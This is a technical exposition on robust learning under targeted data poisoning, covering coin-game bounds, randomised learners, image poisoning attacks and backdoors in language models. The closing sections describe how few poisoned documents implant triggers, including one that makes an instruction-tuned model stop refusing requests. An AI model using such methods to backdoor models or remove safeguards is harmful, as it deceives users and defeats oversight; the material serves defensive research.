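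In the simplest case, η′ = 0, the attacker picks p = q and needs no shift. With 10,000 tosses, 315 edits are then enough to make any deterministic learner err with probability at least 99.99%. By using the shift, an attacker with a larger budget can cause the same failure with a less noisy coin. With η′ = 10%, about 1,530 edits force an error of at least 99.98%, while OPT is at most 40%.

Since √(n ln(2n))/n tends to zero as n grows, a deterministic learner fails at every fixed η, however small, once the sample is large enough. Gao and colleagues showed that every PAC-learnable class remains learnable in the realizable setting when b/n tends to zero, and their voting learner can be deterministic. The coin game proves that no deterministic learner can do the same on noisy labels, even for a class with only two classifiers.

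### Majority vote on 10,000 fair tosses

Majority vote is the natural rule for the coin game. By symmetry, its critical bias is 1/2, so the attacker picks a fair coin. Of 10,000 tosses, about 5,000 show 1, with a standard deviation of 50. If the test toss is 1, the attacker needs a majority of 0s and can get it with b edits when at most about 5,000 + b tosses show 1. The same holds with 0 and 1 swapped. The error under attack is therefore close to the probability that a normal variable is less than b/50 standard deviations above its mean.

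| Edits | Share of the sample | Error of majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 57.9% |
| 25 | 0.25% | 69.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 84.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 97.7% |
| 130 | 1.3% | 99.5% |

No classifier can do better than 50% on a fair coin, so with 130 edits the excess error is 49.5 percentage points. For the same result with one million tosses, the attacker needs 1,300 edits, or 0.13% of the sample. The required share falls as the sample grows because the typical lead of one label over the other in n tosses grows only like √n.

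Majority vote withstands attack on a fair coin best among deterministic rules that predict each label from half of all lists. This follows from a theorem of Lawrence Harper (1966) about which sets of 0–1 lists have the fewest near neighbours. Other rules can be far weaker. If the learner copies the first toss, changing that toss reverses the prediction, and if it predicts 1 only when the number of 1s is odd, changing any single toss does so.

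### A guarantee in proportion to OPT

Deterministic learners can still have a useful guarantee when OPT is small. One simple approach is to treat noisy labels as if the attacker had changed them. The best classifier in H disagrees with about an OPT fraction of the labels in the clean sample, so changing about an OPT + η fraction of the poisoned sample would give a sample that this classifier fits perfectly. A learner for the realizable setting built to withstand this larger budget has a risk of order d(OPT + η). But this multiplies OPT by d, so with d = 20 even 1% noise could produce a large error.

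Hanneke and colleagues remove the factor d from the OPT term. Their voting algorithm has an adversarial risk of at most six times the clean risk of one model, whether or not a perfect classifier exists. For the models, they use a variant of the one-inclusion graph algorithm that follows from work by Philip Long (1999). On m examples with noisy labels, its clean risk is at most C₀(OPT + d/m) for some constant C₀. With parts of 1/(7η) examples, this gives

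adversarial risk ≤ 6C₀·OPT + 42C₀·dη,

or C·OPT + O(dη) with C = 6C₀. Hanneke and colleagues call a learner with this kind of guarantee semi-agnostic, because a fully agnostic guarantee would have C = 1.

This bound is consistent with the coin game. If C were 6 and dη were negligible, the risk would be at most 6% when OPT is 1%. On a fair coin, however, OPT is 50%, so the bound would be 300% and would not limit the risk. An attacker can force an error near 1 only where C·OPT + O(dη) is close to 1 or above, so the noise must be heavy. The bound also restricts the learner's critical bias. Suppose a learner predicts 1 whenever at least 10% of the tosses show 1. Its critical bias is about 10%, and an attacker can force an error near 1 on a coin for which OPT is only 10%, so C must be at least about 10 for that learner.

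The coin game also shows that C must be at least 2. With η′ = 0 and a large n, the attacker forces an error near 1 while OPT is at most 1/2 and η is close to zero. The O(dη) term then goes to zero, so C × 1/2 must be at least 1. Majority vote achieves C = 2 in this game when n is large, with a risk of at most 2·OPT + 2η. If OPT is at least 1/2 − η, the bound is at least 1, so it holds trivially. For smaller OPT, the attacker can reverse the majority on at most about half of samples, and on far fewer as OPT falls, which keeps the risk within the bound.

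Hanneke and colleagues left open the best value of C for general classes and whether randomness would help. Chornomaz and colleagues answered the second question in 2025 by showing that randomised learners can avoid the factor C. They also restated the impossibility result for deterministic learners.

More careful counting of votes takes the deterministic case close to C = 2. The argument that gave the bound 16ηd, with four parts for every edit in the budget, works with any number c > 2 of parts per edit. The vote can then fail only if at least a fraction 1/2 − 1/c of the models are wrong on clean data, so the adversarial risk is at most

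2c/(c − 2)

times the clean risk of one model. This factor is 4 for c = 4, 2.5 for c = 10 and 2.2 for c = 22, and it approaches 2 as c grows.

The models must also have a clean risk close to OPT, so empirical risk minimisation is suitable. By a classical refinement of the usual error bound, for any τ between 0 and 1, its clean risk on m examples is at most (1 + τ)·OPT plus a term of order d ln(m)/(τm). Each part has about 1/(cη) examples, so with a large c and a small τ, the vote achieves any C above 2. The additive term is then dη times a logarithmic factor and a constant that grows as C approaches 2.

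The drawback of a larger c is that each part is smaller. With η = 0.1%, the learner has 100 examples per part at c = 10 but only 45 at c = 22. If OPT is 5% and τ is negligible, the larger c lowers the noise term in the bound from 12.5% to 11%, but it nearly doubles the clean error from small parts. So a C very close to 2 is worthwhile only when dη is much smaller than OPT.

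## Randomised learners when no classifier is perfect

With noisy labels, an attacker can push any deterministic learner's error close to 1, but a learner that uses random bits can stay close to OPT. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and that a learner can reach it on every distribution once n ≥ 1/η. Dagan and Feldman's theorem on stable learners already implied the upper bound when the random bits are hidden from the attacker. Chornomaz and colleagues added a matching lower bound and showed that the upper bound holds even if the attacker sees the bits.

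### A majority of a few random tosses

In the coin game, majority vote over the whole sample fails on a fair coin because the attacker can reverse a typical lead of about √n tosses. Suppose the learner instead picks about k = 1/η tosses at random and predicts their majority. On average, the attacker has altered only one of these k tosses. The typical lead among k fair tosses is about √k, so one altered toss reverses the majority with a probability of order 1/√k, which is √η. The learner can also estimate the coin's bias from k tosses to within about 1/√k, so the clean excess error is also of order √η.

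With 10,000 tosses and 130 edits, η is 1.3% and k is 77. If the coin is fair, the attacker can raise the share of wrong labels from 50% to 51.3%. The majority of 77 random tosses is then wrong about 59% of the time, while the majority of all 10,000 is wrong 99.5% of the time.

This does not carry over to general classes. A learner that trains on a subsample, instead of counting votes, may change its prediction completely because of one altered example, so it needs a subsample with no altered examples, as in Gao and colleagues' defence. With noisy labels, if that defence trains on k examples, its excess error is at most kη plus a term of order √(d/k). The sum is smallest when k is about d^(1/3)/η^(2/3), which makes it of order (dη)^(1/3). If dη is one in a million, (dη)^(1/3) is 1%, whereas √(dη) is 0.1%.

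### Picking a classifier according to its errors

The majority of 77 tosses in effect chooses between two classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1", with probabilities that change gradually with the number of errors each makes on the sample. Chornomaz and colleagues extend this idea to any finite class H. Let L_S(h) be the fraction of examples in S that h gets wrong. Their learner picks each h with probability

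e^(−t·L_S(h)) / W, where t = √(ln|H| / η)

and W is the sum of e^(−t·L_S(h)) over all h in H. If t were zero, the learner would ignore the data. If t were huge, it would nearly always pick the classifier with the fewest errors, and a few edits could change which one that is.

The cost in accuracy follows from a short calculation.

1. Average e^(t·L_S(h)) over the learner's random choice of h. The exponentials cancel in each term, so the average is |H|/W.
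2. W is at least e^(−t·min L_S), the term for the best classifier on the sample. The average is therefore at most |H|·e^(t·min L_S).
3. By Jensen's inequality, e raised to t times the average error is no larger than this average. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's average error on S is at most min L_S + ln|H|/t.

For the chosen t, the extra error ln|H|/t equals √(η ln|H|). The difference between error on the sample and error on D adds a term of order √(ln|H|/n), which is at most of order √(η ln|H|) when n ≥ 1/η.

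The stability argument uses the fact that an attacker within budget can change each L_S(h) by at most η. Each weight e^(−t·L_S(h)), and also W, then changes by a factor of at most e^(tη) in either direction, so the probability of picking any given h changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη). Chornomaz and colleagues conclude that the probability of predicting a given label at x changes by at most 4tη, or 4√(η ln|H|).

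Working with odds gives a smaller bound. The odds of label 1 at x are the total weight of the classifiers that predict 1 there, divided by the total weight of those that predict 0. The attacker can change these odds by a factor of at most e^(2tη), which moves the probability by at most tη/2. Apart from the sampling term, the excess error under attack is then at most

ln|H|/t + tη/2 = 1.5√(η ln|H|).

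In the coin game, |H| is 2, so t is about 7.3 when η is 1.3%. The table compares the three rules on 10,000 tosses with 130 edits, for an attacker who cannot see the random bits.

| Probability of 1 | OPT | Majority of all tosses | Majority of 77 random tosses | Exponential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 99.5% | 59.0% | 54.7% |
| 0.51 | 49% | 86.0% | 58.8% | 54.6% |
| 0.56 | 44% | 44.0% | 51.1% | 51.5% |
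| 0.60 | 40% | 40.0% | 42.8% | 46.7% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 33.0% |

On the fair coin, exponential sampling errs only about 55% of the time. It does worse than majority vote on coins with a clear bias, because it still sometimes picks the less common label. Its largest excess error is about 7.5 percentage points, near a bias of 0.56, compared with about 10 points for the rule that takes the majority of 77 tosses and almost 50 for majority vote.

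### The link to differential privacy

Exponential sampling comes from differential privacy, where it is called the exponential mechanism. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so the output reveals little about that person. Exponential sampling meets this condition with ε = 2t/n. Changing b records then changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(bε) = e^(2tη), the same factor as in the stability argument.

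Resisting a targeted attack is easier than achieving full privacy. Dagan and Feldman point out that if incomes can be any real number, no finite sample is enough for a differentially private algorithm to learn and publish an income cutoff, even though d is only 1. The attacker in the five-step game targets a single prediction, so the learner only has to keep the probability of that prediction stable, which it can do for every class of finite VC dimension.

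### From finite classes to finite VC dimension

The bound √(η ln|H|) is useless if H is infinite. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore first replace H with a finite cover, a set of classifiers from H such that every member of H disagrees with one of them on only a small fraction of the population. The learner works as follows:

1. Split the sample into two halves, and pick a random set T of about k = ½√(d/η) examples from the first half.
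2. For each way in which H can label the points in T, keep one classifier that produces that labelling. There are at most (ek/d)^d of them.
3. Pick one of these classifiers by exponential sampling, counting errors on the second half.

Two classifiers that agree on k random points usually disagree on at most a fraction of order d/k of the population, up to a logarithmic factor. For this k, restricting the choice to the cover therefore adds about √(dη) to the error. The logarithm of the cover's size is at most d·ln(ek/d), so exponential sampling also adds about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

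The set T must be small because one altered point in it could change the whole list of candidates. Even if the attacker makes every edit in the first half, T contains on average only 2kη = √(dη) altered examples. The standard way to build a cover with accuracy ε takes about d/ε² examples. For ε = √(dη) that is 1/η, and the attacker would usually have altered at least one of them. Chornomaz and colleagues use a sharper result that needs only about d/ε examples. Dagan and Feldman's earlier stable learner combined a random subset with exponential sampling in the same way.

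Take a bank with a single income cutoff, a million records and 100 edits, so that η is 1 in 10,000. T then holds 50 records, which leave 51 candidate cutoffs. With t = √(ln 51/η), or about 198, a cutoff that makes one percentage point more errors than another is about a seventh as likely to be the bank's choice. The excess error has four sources:

- If each candidate lies at the next income in T above the cutoffs it represents, the best cutoff differs from its candidate on about 2% of applicants on average.
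- Exponential sampling adds at most 2%.
- The attacker adds at most 2%, whether the edits go to the first half or the second.
- The difference between errors on the sample and in the population adds about 0.2%.

In total, the bank's error under attack is at most about 6 percentage points above OPT.

### An attacker who changes the coin

To show that no learner can do much better, Chornomaz and colleagues consider an attacker who changes the distribution instead of the sample. In the coin game, this attacker sees the test toss and then swaps the coin for one with a slightly different bias, and the learner trains on n fresh tosses of the new coin. More generally, the attacker replaces D with a distribution D′ within total variation distance η of it, so no event's probability changes by more than η. For two coins, this distance is the difference between their biases.

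The formal definition follows *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024), which compares attackers that see the sample before corrupting it with attackers that do not. An attacker who edits the sample can imitate a shift in the distribution. If D and D′ are at distance η, we can draw a pair of examples, one from D and one from D′, that differ with probability η. The attacker replaces each clean example with its paired example from D′, which takes at most ηn edits on average and more than 2ηn with probability at most e^(−ηn/3). A lower bound for shifts of size η therefore also holds for a budget of 2η, apart from this small probability.

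Blanc and Valiant proved the harder converse, that a learner which withstands shifts also withstands edits if it takes a polynomially larger sample and trains on a random subset of it. Their theorem applies to any yes-or-no test of the learner's output, including whether it errs on a particular x.

Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after training on n tosses of a coin with bias p. If the test toss is 1, the attacker lowers the bias to p − η, and if it is 0, raises it to p + η. On a fair coin the learner's error is then

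½ + ½ [F(½ + η) − F(½ − η)].

The excess error is half the rise in F between the two shifted coins, and on other coins it is at least half that rise.

For a majority vote over 10,000 tosses, F rises from about 2% at a bias of 0.49 to about 98% at 0.51, and almost all of its rise happens within 1.3 percentage points of 0.5. A better learner has to make F rise slowly. Copying the first toss gives F(p) = p, but an adversary can then change the output by editing that one toss. Random choices let F rise slowly without making any particular toss decisive.

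But F cannot rise too slowly, because the learner must also do well without an attack. The range of biases from ½ − s to ½ + s can be divided into s/η intervals of width 2η. Let a be the probability that the learner predicts the less common label, averaged over the two coins at the ends of this range.

1. F rises by 1 − 2a over the whole range, and so by (1 − 2a)η/s on an average piece. With the coin at the middle of a random piece, the average excess error is at least half of this, (1 − 2a)η/(2s).
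2. At the two ends, predicting the less common label costs an extra error of 2s each time. The average excess error there is 2sa, even without an attack.
3. Suppose the attacker draws the coin at random, half the time from the midpoints and half the time from the ends. The average excess error is at least (1 − 2a)η/(4s) + sa.

If s = √(η/2), the terms in a cancel, leaving √(η/8), about 0.35√η, for every learner. This ignores rounding, since s/η should be a whole number. With η = 1.3% and a large sample, every learner therefore exceeds OPT by about 4 percentage points on some coin. Exponential sampling never exceeds OPT by much more than 7.5 percentage points.

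### From one coin to d coins

If H has VC dimension d, the attacker takes d points that H shatters, gives each probability 1/d and sets a separate bias for each point's label. Once the attacker knows the test point, it shifts only that point's bias. Since the point has probability 1/d, shifting its bias by dη changes the whole distribution by only η. Replacing η with dη in the bound for one coin then gives an excess error of order √(dη).

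The attacker draws all d biases independently from the hard distribution above, so that the labels at other points are uninformative. The learner's prediction at the test point, averaged over the other biases, then depends only on the bias at that point, as in the one-coin game. The average excess error over all draws is of order √(dη), so at least one fixed set of biases causes an excess error this large.

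Larsen and colleagues remark that lower bounds of this kind are possible because the corruption can depend on the test point. For their own attacker, who does not know the test point, they could not find a general lower bound above the ordinary rate of d/n.

### How large the bounds are

The rate √(dη) is much worse than the rate dη for the realizable setting. The table shows both for d = 20, leaving out constants and logarithms.

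| η | dη (a perfect classifier exists) | √(dη) (noisy labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 1.4% |

With d = 20, √(dη) is 1% when η, the attacker's share of the data, is 5 in a million, whereas dη is 1% when η is 500 in a million. Under the square-root rate, cutting the attacker's share by a factor of four only halves the excess error. The rates differ because noisy labels at a point can be almost evenly split, so the attacker can change the majority by corrupting few examples. Perfect labels at a point all agree, so the attacker has to outnumber them.

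The published upper bound, for η below 1/(4d), is

36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)).

This bound is below 100% only if dη is less than about 4.3 in a million. With d = 20, the bank would need more than 4.6 million records for the bound to offer any protection against a single edit. For the bank with a million records and one cutoff, the formula gives 368%, although the direct calculation gave about 6%. The theorem establishes the rate, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of a particular system's error.

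The published lower bound is √(dη)/36, for dη below 1 and n at least (6/η)·ln(64/√(dη)). The calculation for one coin raises the constant from 1/36 to about 0.35 when dη is small and n is large. The upper bound still has a logarithm that the lower bound lacks. This logarithm is unnecessary for a single coin, but the theorem does not settle whether it is necessary for general classes.

### Why the attacker gains nothing from seeing the random bits

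Chornomaz and colleagues convert any learner with private randomness into one that keeps the same guarantee when its random bits are public, even though a learner whose random bits are known is in effect deterministic.

Let q be the probability that the private learner, trained on the sample it receives, predicts 1 at x. The new learner draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1, and predicts 1 if r ≤ q. It uses the same r for every sample and every x. The attacker can vary q between a lowest value q_min and a highest value q_max by choosing among the samples in the ball.

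- If the true label is 1, the attacker wants q below r. The best edit is the one that gives q_min, and it succeeds with probability 1 − q_min.
- If the true label is 0, the best edit is the one that gives q_max, and it succeeds with probability q_max.

These are the edits the attacker would choose without seeing r, and the probabilities of success are the same. An attacker who knows r can tell whether the attack will work, but cannot use r to find a better one. With exponential sampling on the fair coin, the attacker can move q between about 0.453 and 0.547. If r falls between these values, the attacker can force either prediction, and otherwise the attacker cannot change the prediction.

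The argument requires the attacker to fix D before the learner draws r, as happens in the five-step game. If r were always 0.3, exponential sampling would predict 1 whenever at least 44.2% of the tosses showed 1. An attacker who knew this could choose a coin with a bias of 0.442 and force an error about 99.5% of the time with 130 edits. A bank that hard-coded one value of r in its software would have a deterministic learner with this weakness.

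### Proper and improper versions

Exponential sampling outputs a single member of H, so it is a proper learner, and it achieves the √(dη) rate when its random bits are private. The version with a shared threshold r labels x as 1 wherever q is at least r. For intervals, this region can be two separate pieces, so the learner need not be proper. For income cutoffs, q never falls as income rises, so the region is always everything above some cutoff and the learner stays proper.

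For a finite class, a proper learner can also be robust when its random bits are public. For each h, it adds a random draw from the Gumbel distribution to −t·L_S(h), then outputs the classifier with the highest total, which is a standard way to carry out exponential sampling. Edits within budget move each total by at most tη, so they can change the output only if the top two totals are within 2tη, which happens with probability at most 2tη. The argument does not extend directly to infinite classes, because an attacker who sees the bits would know which examples are in T and could alter them. The shared-threshold learner avoids this because its q averages over every possible T.

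### One distribution that stays hard

Lower bounds in PAC learning usually allow a different hard distribution for each sample size, but in practice a bank collects more data over time from one population. Without an attacker, this distinction greatly affects learning rates. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) recounts work from 2021 showing that, in the realizable setting, the best rate for a fixed distribution can be exponentially fast, 1/n or arbitrarily slow, depending on the class. The paper extends the theory to the agnostic setting.

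Fixing the population gives the learner no such protection against targeted poisoning. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that for every learner there is one distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes. In the lower-bound proof, the attacker draws biases from a finite set that does not depend on n. For one coin and η = 1%, the set has nine members, which are 0.43, 0.57 and the even hundredths from 0.44 to 0.56. At every large enough sample size, at least one of the nine is hard for the learner. Because the set is finite, at least one member must be hard at infinitely many sample sizes, as with the finite set of labellings in the realizable setting.

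The learner might still do well on that coin at many other sample sizes. But the same counting shows that, over arbitrarily long ranges of n, some bias is hard for at least about one sample size in nine. With d coins, the number of combinations grows exponentially in d, so this second guarantee becomes very weak.

### Running time

Chornomaz and colleagues do not analyse computing time. Their learner is practical for income cutoffs, where it compares only a few dozen candidates, but the cover grows quickly with d. With d = 20 and η of one in a million, T has about 2,200 examples, and the number of ways to label them can exceed 10⁴⁸. That is too many classifiers to list, so the learner would need another way to sample from them. The conversion to public bits is efficient if the private learner is, but it requires q, which the learner would usually have to estimate from many runs.

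More is known about attackers who do not know the test point. Blanc measured efficiency by the number of calls to an empirical risk minimisation procedure. To come within ε of the best error, randomised learners need on the order of 1/ε calls for malicious and nasty noise, and 1/ε² if the attacker can only change labels. When the attacker can only change labels, randomness lowers the best error, measured against the true classifier, from 2η to η.

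For targeted attacks, a learner with private bits that makes a single call on a random subsample has excess error of order (dη)^(1/3). Neither Blanc nor Chornomaz and colleagues show whether a polynomial number of calls is enough to reduce this to √(dη).

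## How many changed examples attacks on trained models need

The bounds so far describe the best possible learner on the worst possible distribution, so they do not give the number of examples an attacker would have to change to make a particular neural network mislabel a particular image. Researchers estimate that number by attacking trained models, and the results depend heavily on the model, the attack and the test point.

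### Nearest neighbours and false copies

The exact number of examples an attacker must replace is easy to compute for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives x the most common label among the k training examples closest to it. Gao and colleagues showed that if the correct label leads the runner-up by m votes, this number is m/2, rounded up. The same count applies to a vote among models.

They calculated this number for the 10,000 test images of MNIST, with 60,000 training images. The number grew almost in proportion to k. Attackers who could only delete examples needed far more edits, presumably because the next-nearest image usually has the same label as the deleted one. With a large k, the classifier still labelled about 80% of test images correctly when the attacker could replace 100 training images (0.17% of the set), so its adversarial risk on that training set was about 20%. This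 requires a k above 200, since otherwise 100 edits can tie or reverse even a unanimous vote. Clean accuracy was only slightly lower than with a small k.

Gao and colleagues also proved that the average number of edits an attacker needs per test point equals the sum of the accuracies at budgets of 0, 1, 2 and so on. If accuracy is 80% at 100 edits, it is at least 80% at every smaller budget, so the average is at least about 80 edits.

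No such shortcut is available for neural networks, so Gao and colleagues tried a simple attack that adds b copies of the test image to the training set, all given the label that the model ranks second most likely. They attacked logistic regression (a linear classifier), a two-layer perceptron (a small, fully connected network), a two-layer convolutional network and AlexNet (a larger convolutional network). The neural networks had low error on clean data but were less robust under attack. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how closely such models fit their training data, which here includes the false copies. Nearest neighbours with a large k had somewhat lower accuracy on clean data but kept more of it under attack.

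They also tested two common ways to stop the perceptron from fitting its data too closely. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and L2 regularisation penalises large weights. Both improved clean accuracy but made the network do worse under attack. These results cover one dataset and one attack, so they do not establish a general conflict between accuracy and robustness.

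### Image attacks that keep the correct labels

An attacker who cannot assign labels has a harder task. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack called feature collision. For example, the attacker slightly alters an image of a frog until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the target, an airplane. People still label the altered image "frog", and training on it can make the network classify the airplane as a frog.

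In one experiment, the victim kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only its last layer, on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. For each of 1,099 targets, adding a single image to the training set made the model mislabel the target. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training examples, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. Average accuracy on other images fell by 0.2% from 99.5%.

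The attack was much harder when the victim retrained every layer of a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10. A single poison failed because the network's early layers changed to separate the poison from the target again. With 50 poisons, each containing a faint overlay of the target, the attack made the model classify the target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. For airplanes, it succeeded on 53% of targets chosen at random and on 70% of targets chosen because the model had classified them correctly but with the least confidence.

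These results transferred poorly to other conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt several attacks in a common framework. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials in a setup close to the original. The rate fell to 51% when training included random flips and crops, which are standard practice, and to 7% when the target image was mirrored. They then tested the attacks on a benchmark that let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255.

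The strongest attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch was gradient matching, which designs poisons so that training on them moves the weights toward mislabeling the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, later studied gradient matching with an attacker who knew the victim's architecture and training method. In the table, "altering" is a restricted form of replacing in which the attacker makes small changes to existing images and keeps their labels.

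| Study and attack | Victim and data | Attack class | Poisons | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, feature collision | last layer only, dogs and fish | adding | 1 | 0.06% | 100% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, feature collision with overlay | small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | adding | 50 | 0.1% | about 60% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision | last layer only, 2,500 CIFAR-10 images | altering | 25 | 1% | 22% with a known network, 7% with an unknown one |
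| Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision | three networks from scratch, CIFAR-10 | altering | 500 | 1% | 1.3% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, gradient matching | three networks from scratch, CIFAR-10 | altering | 500 | 1% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, gradient matching | ResNet-18 from scratch, CIFAR-10 airplanes | altering | 500 | 1% | 79% |

At the same budget, gradient matching succeeded 79% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture, but 26% of the time on average across three architectures, two of which the attacker did not know.

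The 79% is an average over unequal cases. Xu and colleagues attacked 100 airplane images, aiming for each of the nine wrong labels, with eight trials per image-label pair. Every trial succeeded for 59% of the pairs, while fewer than 40% of trials succeeded for 17% of them. Much of the difference could be predicted from how often each image received its correct label during training without poison, which Xu and colleagues measured across 100 models. The next table compares dog images at the two extremes of this measure.

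| Images altered | Share | Success on the most reliably classified dogs | Success on the least reliably classified dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 26% | 66% |
| 125 | 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 500 | 1% | 96% | 99% |

Some of the successes on unreliable images need no attack. Across all ten classes, the clean model already gave the attacker's chosen label in about one in eight combinations of image and label. The measure did not consistently predict which images were easy to poison on TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes.

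A larger budget did not always help the attacker. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack's success rate on ten reliably classified images rose from 64% with 500 altered training images to 78% with 1,000, then fell to 73% with 2,500. Since the adversarial risk cannot fall as the budget grows, the decline must come from the attack method or from chance.

### Backdoors in language models

The largest poisoning experiments test backdoors, which work on any input to which the attacker adds a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The attack in the five-step game instead targets one known test point, which the attacker doesn't alter.

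In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic reported that the number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs hardly depends on the size of the training set (Souly, Rando et al., *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data in which random text followed a trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger made the model produce gibberish, which they defined as a rise of more than 50 in the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is.

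The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch its output from English to German when a trigger appeared, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The trigger's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned the instruction-following model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to stop refusing requests when a trigger appeared. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned samples needed, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar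 results.

Anthropic claims the finding only for simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Some evidence from another kind of attack suggests that later training removes part of the effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on text with inserted discussion posts that favoured one of two entities, without a trigger. When the posts made up 0.1% of the text, a 65-million-parameter model preferred the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, against 55.3% for a clean model. At 0.001%, the figure was 58.3%. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709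 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

### When the number matters more than the share

Schwarzschild and colleagues questioned the usual practice of stating budgets as percentages. When they held the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, attack success followed no consistent trend. Two attacks with the same percentage may therefore not be comparable if their training sets differ in size.

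The earlier example of a bank that knows only occupations suggests why a backdoor may need only a fixed number of poisoned examples. The number of records an attacker has to change for one occupation grows with n, but a trigger is like an occupation that appears in no clean record, so the attacker has no direct evidence to outweigh, however much clean data is added. More clean data could still dilute the poison, but Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models compensate by learning from fewer examples.

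The number of changed examples an attack needs also depends on the learner. Against a nearest-neighbour classifier with a fixed k, an attacker never needs more than about k/2 replacements, however large the training set is. If k grows in proportion to the training set, that number can grow too. Partition and vote similarly withstands poisoning of a fixed share of the sample because the number of parts grows with the sample. Ordinary training has no such protection, so attacks on it that succeed with a near-constant number of poisons do not contradict the theorems about learners designed to resist attack.

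The number of poisoned examples needed varies between backdoors. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. However, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. The runs varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, a much weaker test of whether share matters than the hundredfold range Souly and colleagues used in fine-tuning.

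*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial theoretical explanation. In its model of two classes of points, the attacker shifts a fraction π of one class in a fixed direction by a distance α, the strength of the trigger, and relabels these points. A linear classifier responds only to the shift in the average position of the data. For small π, the attack's success then depends on πα², so the required strength grows like 1/√π as π shrinks. If the classifier can also learn a quadratic feature aligned with the trigger, success depends on πα⁴, and the required strength grows only like 1/π^(1/4).

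If the dataset grows twentyfold while the number of poisons stays fixed, the trigger must become 4.5 times stronger against the linear classifier, but only 2.1 times stronger against the one that learns features. The theory explains why extra clean data may give little protection, but it does not predict that the number of poisons needed stays strictly constant as the dataset grows. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other data, attacks on networks that learned features also needed weaker triggers than attacks on networks with fixed features.

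An untargeted attacker instead wants to make the model worse on all clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining data and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was close to Cε^a. The exponent a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time.

This result is surprising because a would be 2 under smooth conditions. Small amounts of poison would move the model's weights by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues obtain other exponents in a regression model where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. If the chance of an example larger than t falls like 1/t⁴, a is 2/3 when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and 3/2 when there is far more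 data than parameters. In this theory the damage depends on the poisoned share. The language-model experiments do not separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of poisons, because each comparison kept the total amount of text fixed, so both rose together.

### What a success rate implies about adversarial risk

If an attack on a known test point succeeds, a harmful sample lies within the attacker's budget. The share of successful attacks on randomly chosen test points therefore estimates a lower bound on the adversarial risk for that learner, training set and budget. In Xu and colleagues' work, the attacker did not know the random starting weights of the victim's network, so the results correspond to the version of the risk with private randomness.

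The true risk may be much higher. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave one specified wrong label, and they averaged the results over all nine wrong labels. In the game, any wrong label counts, so the attacker can pick the easiest one for each image. The attacker can also insert false labels and conspicuous images, which these experiments did not allow. But the 79% applies only to airplanes, one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10.

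Adversarial risk is an average over random test points, so the right quantity to compare with it is an attack's average success over random images. But such averages hide the images that are hardest to poison, so Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on those images, which is a stricter test of an attack method.

A failed attack does not establish an upper bound on adversarial risk. Against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, feature collision succeeded in 1.3% of trials, so someone who tried only that attack might have thought the networks were safe. Gradient matching succeeded in 26% of trials with the same benchmark and budget. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every sample within the attacker's budget, such as the exact count for nearest neighbours or the certificates behind certified accuracy.

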